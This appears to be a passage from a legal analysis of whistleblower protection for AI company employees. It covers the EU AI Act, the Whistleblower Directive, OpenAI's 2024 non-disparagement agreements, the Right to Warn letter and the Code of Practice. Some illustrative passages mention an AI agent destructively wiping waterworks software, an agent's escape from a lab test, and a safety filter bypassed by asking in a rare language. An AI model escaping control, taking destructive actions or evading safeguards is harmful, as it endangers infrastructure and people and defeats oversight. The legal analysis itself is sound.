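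At EU level the declaration is probably enough, because Article 87 does not require the annex to list the Act. The omission could do harm in national law. If a dismissed employee sues under a law that defines its scope by copying the annex, that law will not mention the AI Act until the national parliament updates it. Koivula and Koch expected some member states to lag behind. Whether the employee could then rely on Article 87 itself in court is a separate question. The omission can also mislead an engineer who checks the annex, does not find the AI Act, and wrongly concludes that she has no protection.

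### The gap year

Under Article 113, the AI Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but one exception brought the duties of model providers, including Articles 53 and 55, forward to 2 August 2025. No exception covers Article 87, so for a year an employee who reported a breach of Article 55 had no express protection.

The legislators could easily have avoided this by adding Article 87 to the same exception, which already brought forward an individual article, Article 78, on the confidentiality of information that authorities obtain. In their defence, the AI Office's powers over model providers also began only in August 2026, so it could not have forced a company to answer or fined it during the gap year. But an employer can dismiss someone for a report whether or not the regulator can act on it.

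Article 87 would not have protected an engineer who reported in October 2025 that her company had just released a new model with systemic risk without evaluating it. If she had waited until September 2026 to report, it apparently would have, because the company's omission had been an infringement since the release. Because of this gap, staff had a reason to stay silent for most of a year. It is less clear whether Article 87 protects an engineer who reported in June 2026 and was dismissed in September. The article contains no transitional rule, so a court would have to decide whether the date of the report or the date of the dismissal counts.

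The EU did not move Article 87's application date when it amended the AI Act in 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before that date. Its amendments skip from Article 77 to Article 95, so Article 87 is unchanged, and Recital 40 restates 2 August 2026 as the Act's general date of application.

The amending regulation postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Whistleblower protection already covers these systems, but until the duties apply, an employee whose company sells facial recognition software without any risk management cannot report a breach of the high-risk rules. Towards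 the end of 2027, she could report that a breach was very likely.

### Was the AI Act already covered as product-safety law?

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) argued in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) that the gap did not really exist. The Directive has covered product safety since 2019, so AIWI reasoned that it already covered the AI Act if the Act is a product-safety law.

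The text of the AI Act partly supports this argument. Much of the Act works like product law, with CE marking, recalls and market surveillance authorities. Article 2(9) leaves intact the rules in "other Union legal acts related to consumer protection and product safety", and the word "other" suggests that the AI Act is one of them. But this description fits the Act's rules on AI systems better than its rules on models. A model provider's duty to have a copyright policy, for instance, has little to do with safety.

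The larger difficulty is that the Directive covers product safety through the laws identified in its annex, so resembling product law is not enough. AIWI would need to find an existing entry broad enough to include the AI Act, and its commentary does not cite one. The argument also makes Article 87 seem unnecessary. AIWI could reply that legislators sometimes confirm existing law, and that recital 107 encourages them to do so, but this does not easily explain why they would have postponed a mere confirmation until 2026.

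Despite this argument, AIWI warned insiders in the same commentary that they would have no legal protection from retaliation in the EU until August 2026 and would have to rely on confidentiality until then.

The Commission was more cautious. According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), it stated that protection would "not automatically apply" to reports of AI Act infringements before 2 August 2026, but that some reports involving product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security already qualified. On this view, protection before that date depended on whether the same facts also broke a law that the Directive covered. An engineer who reported in early 2026 that the company had never tested whether its model could help someone build a weapon probably had no protection. The engineer probably would have been protected for reporting that users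 could extract patients' records from the model, because the leak would breach data protection law.

The Commission's reading is better, but AIWI's could still have helped an employee who believed it, because the reasonable-grounds test would not have required her to prove that AIWI was right. Her employer would have replied that both the Commission and AIWI had publicly warned against counting on protection.

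### What a model developer's employee can report

Since August 2026 an employee can report a breach of the AI Act without relying on a second law. A data engineer may know, for example, that her company trained its latest model on a large collection of pirated books and deliberately left them out of the published summary of training material that Article 53 requires. She can report the false summary as an infringement of Article 53 without having to decide whether the training itself broke copyright law, a question lawyers could argue about for years. If the AI Office then asks the company about its sources and receives a misleading answer, the company risks a separate fine under Article 101, and an employee who knows the answer is misleading can report that too.

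Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. The Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

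In a hypothetical case, an agent running on the company's model wipes the control software of a waterworks, and the operator has to rebuild the system from scratch. The provider's incident team traces the fault to the model, but managers blame the operator's settings and decide not to tell the AI Office. A member of the team can report the managers' silence as an infringement. Their explanation may not excuse them, because the definition of a serious incident includes indirect causes. Her case would be weaker if the operator had restored everything from a backup within an hour, since the disruption would not have been irreversible. Even then, she would keep her protection if she had reasonable grounds to think the company had to report the incident.

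### Research and testing before release

In both examples the model is already on the market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts a system into service. A team that tests a new model's ability to design pathogens and takes poor precautions may be breaking other laws, but the AI Act does not cover the test.

Taken literally, the exclusion conflicts with some of the providers' duties. A company may have to notify the Commission during training, when the model reaches the computing threshold. It must also assess risks that arise from a model's development. One way to reconcile most of these rules is to let the company organise its research as it likes, provided it has done the evaluations that Article 55 requires by the time it releases the model. The notification duty still fits poorly with this reading, because it can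 fall due months before release.

On this reading, whether the Directive covers an employee's report depends largely on how she words it. If she writes that the laboratory's tests are reckless, she describes an activity that the Act excludes. But the Directive covers a report that the company will release the model on Friday without the required evaluation, because that infringement is very likely to happen.

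The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. This matters for the attacks of summer 2026, but the article does not settle whether an agent's accidental escape turns a laboratory test into a real-world one. It also requires companies to follow other EU law during their tests, so an employee may be able to report the escape as a breach of another law that the Directive covers.

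Article 2(6) excludes models that a company develops and puts into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development, so a model that also serves paying customers does not qualify. But a company that trains a model only to help its own researchers design the next one could try to rely on the exclusion, even if that model is more capable than anything the company sells.

### Models that stay inside the company

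A company can also use a powerful model for months without releasing it. On the wording alone, the Act's definitions do not cover a general-purpose model that only the company's staff use. "Placing on the market" means first supplying a model or system for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. "Putting into service" includes a company's own use, but the definition mentions only AI systems.

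The Commission's broader reading, under which some internal use counts as placing a model on the market, narrows the gap. Using an unreleased model to run the company's public chatbot is probably essential to a service for others, but using it only to speed up experiments by the company's researchers in San Francisco probably is not. In cases between these, an employee can cite the Commission's guidelines as a reason for believing that the Act applied. A court may find her belief reasonable even if it disagrees with the Commission about the law.

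The gap is most troubling for security. A thief can do as much damage with an unreleased model as with a released one, and perhaps more. But the cybersecurity duty in Article 55 does not apply to a model that is not on the market, so an employee who reports that the company has poorly protected the model's weights may not be reporting an infringement of the Act.

### Dangers that break no rule

EU legislators knew from the start that a system can comply with the Act and still be dangerous. The Commission's 2021 proposal allowed national authorities to act against such systems, and Article 82 now gives them this power over high-risk systems. Similarly, the AI Office can evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate the risk itself, even if it does not suspect an infringement. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the provider to reduce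 the risk.

Article 87 protects only people who report infringements, so it has no counterpart to these powers. If a researcher's warning persuades the AI Office to examine a dangerous model, the Office can act on what it finds even if the company has broken no rule. But if the company dismisses her for the warning, she must convince a court that she had reasonable grounds to suspect an infringement, and she would have undermined that claim if she had told the Office that the company fully complied with the law.

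## 2024: OpenAI's exit agreements and the call for a right to warn

Some of the people who left OpenAI in 2024 thought the company's course was dangerous, but no law yet covered most of the risks that worried them. Most departing employees had also signed a contract never to criticise the company. Piper (2024) revealed these contracts on 17 May in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, an article on the news site Vox.

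### What leavers had to sign

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, a share in the company's value. Employees earned it in stages, and the portion already earned is called vested equity. Vox reported that equity often made up most of an employee's expected pay, and that staff thought of vested equity as theirs, like salary already paid.

Under the founding documents of the holding company that managed OpenAI's equity, former employees would lose their vested equity unless they signed a general release within 60 days. Signing a general release means giving up legal claims against a company. Many employers ask for one, so an employee who noticed this condition when joining had little reason to worry about it.

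The release that OpenAI sent to departing employees went much further. It contained a non-disparagement agreement that barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and it prohibited them from even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Piper reported that anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

Because of this secrecy, former employees could not explain why they were silent. Someone considering a job at OpenAI might have asked three of them about the company, heard nothing bad, and taken that as a good sign.

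Departing employees also had little time to decide whether to sign. In two cases that Vox examined, the exit documents expired after seven days. When one person asked for another week, a company representative insisted on the deadline. Another, who asked for two more weeks, received an email warning that refusing to sign could affect their equity.

OpenAI offered departing employees only the equity they had already earned in return for their lifelong silence. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that the threat to take it back was "egregious and unusual". A court might have refused to enforce such a one-sided agreement, but a former employee would have had to risk losing the equity to find out.

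One departing employee declined to sign the first version and sought legal advice. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead wrote that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. A tender offer is an organised sale in which staff of a private company can turn their equity into cash, and OpenAI decided when to hold one. Without these sales, he would have had no obvious way to sell equity that was worth a great deal on paper. The holding company's documents gave OpenAI complete discretion over who could sell and let it reduce the equity of anyone it dismissed to zero.

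### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's retreat

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in the spring of 2024, refused to sign its exit agreement. According to Quartz, he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence, a more advanced form of AI that it was trying to build. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, an opinion piece by Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million.

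Reports differ on whether Kokotajlo lost his vested equity. Quartz wrote that he had, while Engadget's *OpenAI scraps controversial nondisparagement agreement with employees* called it unclear whether a former employee who had refused to sign would get the equity back. OpenAI maintained that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. Kokotajlo had good reason to expect the loss when he refused to sign, because the company's papers provided for it. But if OpenAI's statement was true, he still owned the equity, and Sayidali and colleagues are right to say that he "gambled" it.

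Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on 18 May, the day after Piper's article. He wrote that the company had never taken back vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He said that the provision should never have been in any document, and that he had not known about it but should have. Fortune (2024) quoted him as calling it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" while running OpenAI.

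Four days later, Vox published documents that made Altman's claim of ignorance harder to believe. He had signed the holding company's founding documents on 10 April 2023. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter that required a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep vested equity. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

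OpenAI's representatives used the provision that spring to press departing employees to sign, so someone at the company understood it well enough, even if an executive's signature does not prove that the executive read every clause. OpenAI had never carried out the threat, but that was of little help to departing employees, since most of them had signed because of the threat.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. According to Bloomberg, the release covered a majority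 of past employees.

OpenAI had not promised that everyone could take part in tender offers regardless of what they had signed or said. A spokesperson told Vox only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change. OpenAI's statement also concerned only criticism, so former staff still had to keep the company's information confidential.

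### The open letter of June 2024

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). It called on companies to let their staff warn outsiders about risks, and confidentiality was one of its main complaints. Eleven of the thirteen worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two at Google DeepMind. All four who were still at OpenAI signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

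The signatories wrote that AI companies had information that others lacked, with only weak duties to share it with governments and none to share it with civil society. The companies also had financial reasons to avoid oversight. The signatories argued that, until governments supervised the companies effectively, current and former staff were among the few people who could hold them to account, but confidentiality agreements prevented staff from doing so.

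The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because they "focus on illegal activity", whereas many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. This was a fair description at the time, since the Council of the European Union had approved the AI Act only two weeks earlier and nobody yet had to comply with it. Now that the Act's duties apply, the argument is weaker in the EU, though it still holds for dangerous conduct that breaks no rule.

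The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce an agreement that bars criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". This wording is broad enough to include shutting a critic out of a tender offer.
2. The company will help to create an anonymous process through which current and former staff can raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation. Staff must be able to verify that the process is anonymous.
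3. The company will support open criticism and let current and former staff raise their concerns with the same bodies or with the public, provided that they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. The company will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should use it first. Until then, they should remain free to go public.

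OpenAI had met most of the first principle before the letter appeared, by dropping its standard non-disparagement clause and promising not to cancel equity. The other three principles went much further and would have let staff take their concerns outside the company, in some cases disclosing confidential information.

Like the Whistleblower Directive, the fourth principle generally puts public disclosure last. But the Directive requires a disclosure to concern a breach of a listed law, while the signatories wanted to protect any concern about risk. William Saunders, one of the signatories, defined such a concern in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* as an argument that a system is causing harm or could cause it in the future. His definition would cover an engineer who fears a pandemic as well as one who thinks a chatbot makes pupils lazy. A company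 could reasonably object that it would have to accept the publication of internal documents in both cases.

The principles were also voluntary. An employee who relied on them and lost her job would have had to argue that the company had made her a binding promise, which would be hard to prove from a statement of support for a "culture of open criticism".

### The case for confidentiality

Non-disclosure agreements are standard at technology companies, as Bloomberg noted, and AI developers have good reasons to use them. A competitor could save a lot of time and money by learning how a company trained its best model. Criminals could use an internal report on how testers got past a model's safeguards. Engineers may also stop writing down their doubts if they expect their emails to appear in a newspaper, making it harder for the company to find its own mistakes.

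The signatories accepted part of this case. They wanted to protect trade secrets and agreed that people raising concerns should not release confidential information unnecessarily. Saunders distinguished trade secrets, which would help another organisation copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions or details of safety systems that give the company no competitive advantage. The letter's third principle would have allowed a researcher to tell the public that managers had ignored a failed test, but not to publish the method for training the model.

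Saunders's distinction addresses the risk from competitors better than the risk from attackers. Suppose a company's filter against questions about biological weapons fails whenever someone asks in a particular rare language. A competitor would gain nothing from knowing this, so it is not a trade secret by his definition, but publishing it before the company fixes the filter could help someone build a weapon. A researcher could warn that the filter is unreliable without naming the language, which would be consistent with the signatories' caution about unnecessary disclosure, but she would still have to judge how much disclosure was necessary.

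These reasons do not support a ban on criticism. Under the agreements of early 2024, a former employee could have lost her equity for calling OpenAI's published safety plan inadequate, even though such criticism reveals no secret.

A company can also use confidentiality rules as a pretext for removing critics. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety teams, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. Balesni wrote that he had never shared the company's intellectual property, that it had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and that the stated reason for the dismissals was a pretext. OpenAI denied this.

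Outsiders cannot decide between these accounts without seeing what information the three shared and with whom. The Directive's reversed burden of proof exists for disputes of this kind, but it might not have helped them even in Europe. It applies only if the person reported or publicly disclosed a breach in a way that meets the Directive's conditions. A conversation with outside researchers about how to test a model is usually neither a report nor a public disclosure, and an independent evaluator is not a competent authority.

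### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In June 2024 one or more OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the laws on shares and other investments. A letter to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, followed on 1 July. The Washington Post obtained the letter from Senator Chuck Grassley's office and made it public that month in *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*.

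The complaint rested partly on Rule 21F-17(a), which the SEC adopted under the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform of 2010. The rule prohibits anyone from impeding a person's communication with the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, expressly including by enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI was a private company, but US securities law also covers fraud in the sale of private companies' shares.

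According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024), the whistleblowers' lawyer alleged that OpenAI's agreements prohibited staff from telling the SEC about securities violations and made them give up any right to a whistleblower award. The SEC can pay whistleblowers a share of the penalties that result from their information, so waiving awards removes one of the main incentives to come forward.

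Whistleblower Network News described the first problem differently, saying that the non-disparagement clauses contained no exemption for disclosures to the SEC. On that account, the clauses could discourage reports to the SEC without mentioning it. A former employee who has promised never to criticise the company, and who finds no exception in the text, will probably assume that the promise extends to regulators. If the agreement itself is secret, she cannot easily check whether it does.

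The whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's earlier agreements and to review the company's current efforts, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). An investigation still had a purpose after OpenAI decided in May to release former staff. The release could not undo any silence that an illegal clause had already caused, and a penalty might have deterred other companies from using one.

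Even if the SEC complaint had fully succeeded, it would have done little for a right to warn. The SEC rule protects communication with the SEC about securities law. It would help an engineer who knows that her company lied to investors about the safety of its models, but not one who wants to tell a newspaper that an honestly described model is too dangerous to sell. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) presented the case as an AI safety matter. The firm represented the whistleblowers, and its description of the contracts as illegal was their allegation, not a court's finding.

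No outcome of the SEC complaint is publicly known. Stephen Kohn, the whistleblowers' lawyer, told The Washington Post in July 2024 that the SEC had responded, but the newspaper could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. In a letter to Altman on 1 August, Grassley (2024) expressed concern that the agreements might be stifling protected disclosures to regulators. Grassley later proposed a federal law to protect AI whistleblowers.

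### The same clauses under EU law

Suppose an AI developer in Dublin gives the same exit papers to an engineer who leaves in October 2026. She knows that the company falsified the safety tests of a model with systemic risk, in breach of the AI Act.

Article 24 of the Directive bars waivers, so the company could not use the confidentiality or non-disparagement clause to stop her from reporting this to a competent authority. In the report, she could accuse her former managers of lying if she had reasonable grounds to believe they had. Both clauses would otherwise remain in force.

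The Directive does not require companies to write this exception into their agreements, so a void clause may still silence someone who does not know it is void. The Directive's best answer to this is Article 23, which requires member states to penalise anyone who hinders a report or tries to. An authority could treat a seven-day deadline and a blanket promise of silence as an attempt to hinder a report, at least if the company knew that the engineer had something to report. This would be harder to argue for standard papers that every departing employee receives. The SEC rule has an advantage here because it covers impediments to communication and expressly mentions confidentiality agreements.

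#### Criticism in public

The non-disparagement clause also could not stop her from going public about the false tests if she met one of the conditions in Article 15, such as the authority failing to act in time. If she went to a newspaper first without a reason that the Directive accepts, the Directive would give her no right to do so, and Article 24 would not protect her. The company could then try to enforce the clause, even though her accusation was true.

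The clause would also bind her if she criticised lawful conduct, which Kokotajlo wanted to be free to do. He left because he distrusted how OpenAI would behave, and the Directive would not have given him a right to say so even if he had worked in Dublin.

She would have to rely on other law. A court may find a lifelong ban excessive under national contract law, particularly if the company gave nothing new in return. She could also invoke freedom of expression under the European Convention on Human Rights. The judgment in *Halet* could help her because it extends to disclosures about lawful conduct, but Halet had not accepted a separate payment for his silence. A court would probably be less sympathetic to someone who had taken legal advice and accepted a generous severance payment than to someone who had signed within a week to keep what she had already earned.

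#### The equity

If the company cancelled her equity because she had reported the false tests, it would be retaliating. The Directive lists financial loss as an example of retaliation and also bans threats, so OpenAI's defence that it had never taken anyone's equity would not be enough. Excluding her from a tender offer should also count as retaliation, since she would lose money.

The harder case is a threat to cancel her equity because she will not sign. Retaliation must follow from a report or public disclosure. If she has made neither, the Directive does not forbid the threat, though national employment law may. If she reported in September and refused to sign in October, she could show a report and a loss, and the company would have to justify the loss. It would reply that it treats everyone who refuses the same way. She could answer that refusing to give up rights that cannot be waived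 under Article 24 does not justify a penalty. Her argument seems the stronger one if the papers contain no exception for whistleblowers, but it is weaker if they do, because she could then have signed without losing those rights.

#### Legal claims, awards and secrecy

By signing the general release, she would give up her legal claims against the company. Article 24 protects remedies as well as rights, so the release could not excuse later retaliation, such as a bad reference in December. Its effect on claims she already has is less clear. If nobody could waive an existing claim, no whistleblower could settle out of court, which would be a strange result. A court might therefore accept a settlement in which the company pays her for a claim that both sides know about. A release that covers unknown claims in exchange for equity she already owns looks much more like the kind of waiver that Article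 24 forbids.

The waiver of whistleblower awards would survive, but only because the Directive gives whistleblowers no share of any fine, so there would be no award to waive.

She could show the agreement to an authority if this was necessary to expose the breach, for example because managers had offered it to her the day after she objected to the false tests. She should also be able to show it to an adviser, since the Directive entitles her to free, independent advice on her rights. But she may not be protected if she reports only that her company makes everyone sign the agreement, because the annex to the Directive does not list the Directive itself among the laws whose breach people can report.

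### Which country's law governs the contract

An American company may write into the Dublin engineer's contract that Californian law applies. EU law allows this, but Article 8 of the Rome I Regulation, which determines the law that applies to contracts, limits the effect on employees. They keep the protections that no agreement can remove under the law that would apply without that clause, normally the law of the country where they habitually work. Ireland's rules against waiving whistleblower rights appear to be this type of protection, so the engineer should keep them.

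A temporary posting does not change the country where an employee habitually works. If the company sends an employee based in Dublin to San Francisco for three months, Irish law still protects her, but a Californian colleague who spends three months in Dublin does not normally gain that protection. Most of the people who signed OpenAI's agreements presumably worked in the United States, where they could not have relied on the Directive regardless of what the agreements said.

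Claims over equity are more complicated because the employer may not be the company that issues it. OpenAI's provisions for cancelling equity were in the founding documents of a separate holding company. Rome I does not apply to company law matters, such as a company's internal organisation, so a developer with the same structure could argue that American law alone decides who keeps their units. The engineer would reply that the units were part of her pay and that her employer had used them to punish her. An Irish court could accept this and order the employer to compensate her without ruling on who owns the units.

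She could probably bring that case at home. The Brussels I Regulation, which sets the EU's rules on jurisdiction, lets employees sue in the country where they habitually work, even if the employer is based outside the EU. A clause in her contract sending all disputes to a San Francisco court would not prevent this, because an employer can rely on such a clause only if both sides agreed to it after the dispute arose. Collecting the money could be harder. If the employer had no assets in Europe, she would have to ask an American court to enforce the Irish judgment.

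## November 2024 to July 2025: non-retaliation in the Code of Practice

In October 2024, four months after employees of AI companies called for a right to warn, independent experts selected by the AI Office began writing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. They revised their drafts after each round of comments from companies, researchers and civil society. The whistleblower rules are in the chapter on safety and security, which concerns only providers of models with systemic risk. The drafters expected there to be between 5 and 15 such companies at any one time, according to Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute.

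The rules took a different form in each version:

| | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Measure 19 | Commitment 18 | Commitment II.13 | One of seven examples under Measure 8.3 |
| Basis in the AI Act | Article 87 | Article 87 | Articles 55 and 56 | Article 55 |
| Retaliation | "Appropriate" protection | Protection as under the Directive | None against workers who inform authorities about systemic risks | The same idea, as a sign of a healthy risk culture |
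| AI Office mailbox for reports | Tell employees | Tell everyone covered | Tell workers every year | Not among the examples |

### From Article 87 to a separate commitment

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald et al., 2024) would have committed Signatories to setting up whistleblowing channels and protecting "covered persons and activities". This added almost nothing to the Whistleblower Directive. But the drafters also asked readers whether further whistleblowing measures might help companies assess and mitigate systemic risk, a question about safety rather than about enforcing the law.

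Because many readers wanted the Code to repeat the Directive's main duties, the same group's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed them, including the deadlines for acknowledging a report and giving feedback. It also proposed six performance indicators. Companies would have offered an anonymous channel specifically for concerns about models with systemic risk, although the Directive leaves anonymous reporting to the member states. They would also have recorded how many AI-related reports they received, what these concerned and how quickly they responded.

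The December draft introduced a small gap by paraphrasing the Directive. The Directive's duty to set up a reporting channel starts at 50 employees, but the draft bound companies with "more than 50 employees" and encouraged those with fewer than 50 to do something similar, so neither provision covered a company with exactly 50.

Some commenters in the next round objected that such differences would create legal ambiguity, while several small companies and civil society groups wanted to keep the reference to the Directive. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) moved the reference to a proposed recital and included a separate commitment, II.13, entitled "Non-retaliation protections". Signatories would have promised not to retaliate against any worker who gave the AI Office or, as appropriate, a national authority information about systemic risks from the company's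 models.

Commitment II.13 was a new promise rather than a summary of existing law. The drafters derived it from the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks in Article 55(1)(b) of the AI Act, so it covered workers even if they had not seen a breach of any law. The drafters called it "modest" and intended it partly for companies with fewer than 50 employees, because some readers mistakenly believed that the Directive did not apply to such companies. Small companies generally need no internal reporting channel, but the Directive's ban on retaliation applies to companies of any size.

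Marcus criticised the March draft for diluting the Code's safeguards and said that the whistleblower protections were "seemingly stripped back". The draft had indeed dropped the promise of an internal channel and the records that would have shown whether it worked. However, the Directive still required larger companies to provide their staff with a channel, and the March draft offered more than the December one to a researcher worried about a danger that broke no law.

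The March draft gave more protection to outside researchers than to staff. Signatories would have promised not to take legal or technical action against independent researchers who tested their released models and published the results. The researchers would have had to follow rules, such as telling the company what they had found and then waiting an agreed period of up to 30 days before publishing. Commitment II.13 gave signatories' own workers no protection for publishing anything.

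### How the commitment became an example

The final Code has no separate commitment on non-retaliation. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, has ten safety commitments, down from sixteen, and lists non-retaliation as the last example under Commitment 8, which covers responsibility for systemic risk inside a company. The chapter gives no reason for the move.

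Industry pressure for a shorter and less demanding Code is a plausible cause of the change. Project DISCO, an industry blog, argued that any requirement beyond the AI Act would put Signatories at a disadvantage against companies that refused to sign. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the drafters to merge overlapping commitments. But the paper's specific complaints concerned matters such as outside testing, evaluators' qualifications and near-miss reporting. It did not mention non-retaliation, so the change may have been a by-product of shortening the text.

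Commitment 8 obliges Signatories to define who is responsible for managing systemic risk, to give those people adequate resources, and to promote a healthy risk culture. Under Measure 8.3, which covers risk culture, they must also take appropriate measures to ensure that the people responsible take "a reasoned and balanced approach to systemic risk". The binding part of the measure ends there. Seven "examples of indicators" of a healthy risk culture follow, joined by "and/or":

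1. Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework to staff.
2. Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk.
3. People who assess and mitigate risks have suitable incentives and enough independence.
4. Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework.
5. Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on their reports.
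6. The company informs workers of its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes the policy easy to find, for example on its website.
7. The company does not retaliate in any form against a person "publishing or providing information" about systemic risks to competent authorities.

The fourth and fifth indicators depend on results. A company does not meet the fourth if it surveys its staff and finds that they are afraid to speak. It does not meet the fifth if nobody uses its reporting channel, although an outsider could not tell whether staff were afraid to use it or had nothing to report.

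The list does not include a duty to tell workers about an AI Office mailbox. Signatories had therefore made no specific promise to tell their staff about the AI Office's reporting channel when it opened in November 2025. Under Measure 9.1, however, they had promised to tell users, companies that build on their models and other third parties about any direct channels for reporting serious incidents.

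### Has a Signatory promised not to retaliate?

A company's lawyer would emphasise the word "examples". On this loose reading, a Signatory has to promote a healthy risk culture but can choose how, and "and/or" suggests that it does not need every indicator. The drafters were more exact in Measure 8.1, where they listed four steps and wrote that a company taking all of them would be presumed to comply. Measure 8.3 contains no similar presumption. The drafting history also favours the company, because the drafters had a firm commitment on non-retaliation in March and then dropped it.

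On a strict reading of Measure 8.3, a company cannot promote a healthy risk culture while punishing people who tell the authorities about systemic risks. In the chapter's recitals, signatories accept that every commitment must serve the assessment and mitigation of systemic risk, and that this purpose is particularly important in interpreting the text. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the same purpose. Another recital preserves the duties under the Directive and mentions Measure 8.3 by name, which suggests that the drafters considered the measure relevant to whistleblowers.

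The loose reading works well for surveys and yearly notices, because a company without them can show in other ways that its staff speak freely, but it works badly for retaliation. Once a company has dismissed someone for talking to a regulator, colleagues will probably keep their own concerns to themselves, even if the chief executive encourages openness. The most defensible view is that Signatories have not separately promised never to retaliate, but that proven retaliation over a systemic risk is strong evidence that they have broken the promise they did make.

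The AI Office would struggle to prove that a company's risk culture was unhealthy if the company dismissed one engineer, gave a plausible reason and had reassuring survey results. It would have a much stronger case if several members of a safety team lost their jobs within weeks of contacting the authorities.

### Where the Code goes further than the Directive

The non-retaliation indicator covers information about systemic risks, whether or not anyone has broken a law. It therefore covers a researcher who warns a competent authority about a danger she believes is legal, but the Directive does not. This partly meets the demand in the 2024 open letter.

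The indicator also covers earlier stages of a model's development. The AI Act excludes research and testing before release, but Signatories accept in the Code that they should manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development. An engineer could therefore report a danger in an unfinished model without first working out whether the Act's exclusion applied.

An employee would need reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true, as under the Directive, but she would not need a view on which law covered it. The indicator also does not limit her to information necessary to expose the problem. Industry can fairly object that she could hand over far more confidential material than an authority needs and still argue that the company should not punish her.

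As worded, the indicator applies to anyone who acquired the information through work for the Signatory, including contractors and people outside Europe, such as an engineer in San Francisco with a Californian contract. The AI Office cannot order a Californian employer to reinstate her. But if the team that tests a model for the European market works in San Francisco, how the company treats that team is relevant to whether its risk management works.

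### Where the Code offers less

The Directive covers many subjects that the indicator does not. An engineer who reports that her company left pirated books out of its published training summary is reporting a breach of Article 53 of the AI Act, but she is probably not reporting a systemic risk. The indicator also leaves out the relatives and colleagues whom the Directive protects.

The Code's non-retaliation example also does not cover someone whom the company punishes for raising a concern with her own manager. The Directive, by contrast, protects internal reports of breaches. Under the Code, she would have to rely on its other examples, such as the freedom to challenge decisions, or on the general duty to promote a healthy risk culture.

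The March draft named the AI Office as a recipient of reports, whereas the final text mentions only "competent authorities". The AI Office should still count, because the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. It is less clear whether the phrase includes authorities outside the EU, such as a regulator in California.

The Code's greatest weakness is that an employee cannot enforce it in court. If a Signatory dismisses an engineer in Dublin for reporting a falsified safety test, she can sue under the Irish law that implements the Directive, and the employer has to justify the dismissal. If it dismisses her for reporting a danger that breaks no law, the Code gives her no claim to compensation and does not reverse the burden of proof. She can report the dismissal to the AI Office, but she may get nothing even if the office acts against the company. She might have a claim under national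 employment law if the company has repeated the Code's promise of non-retaliation in its own staff policy.

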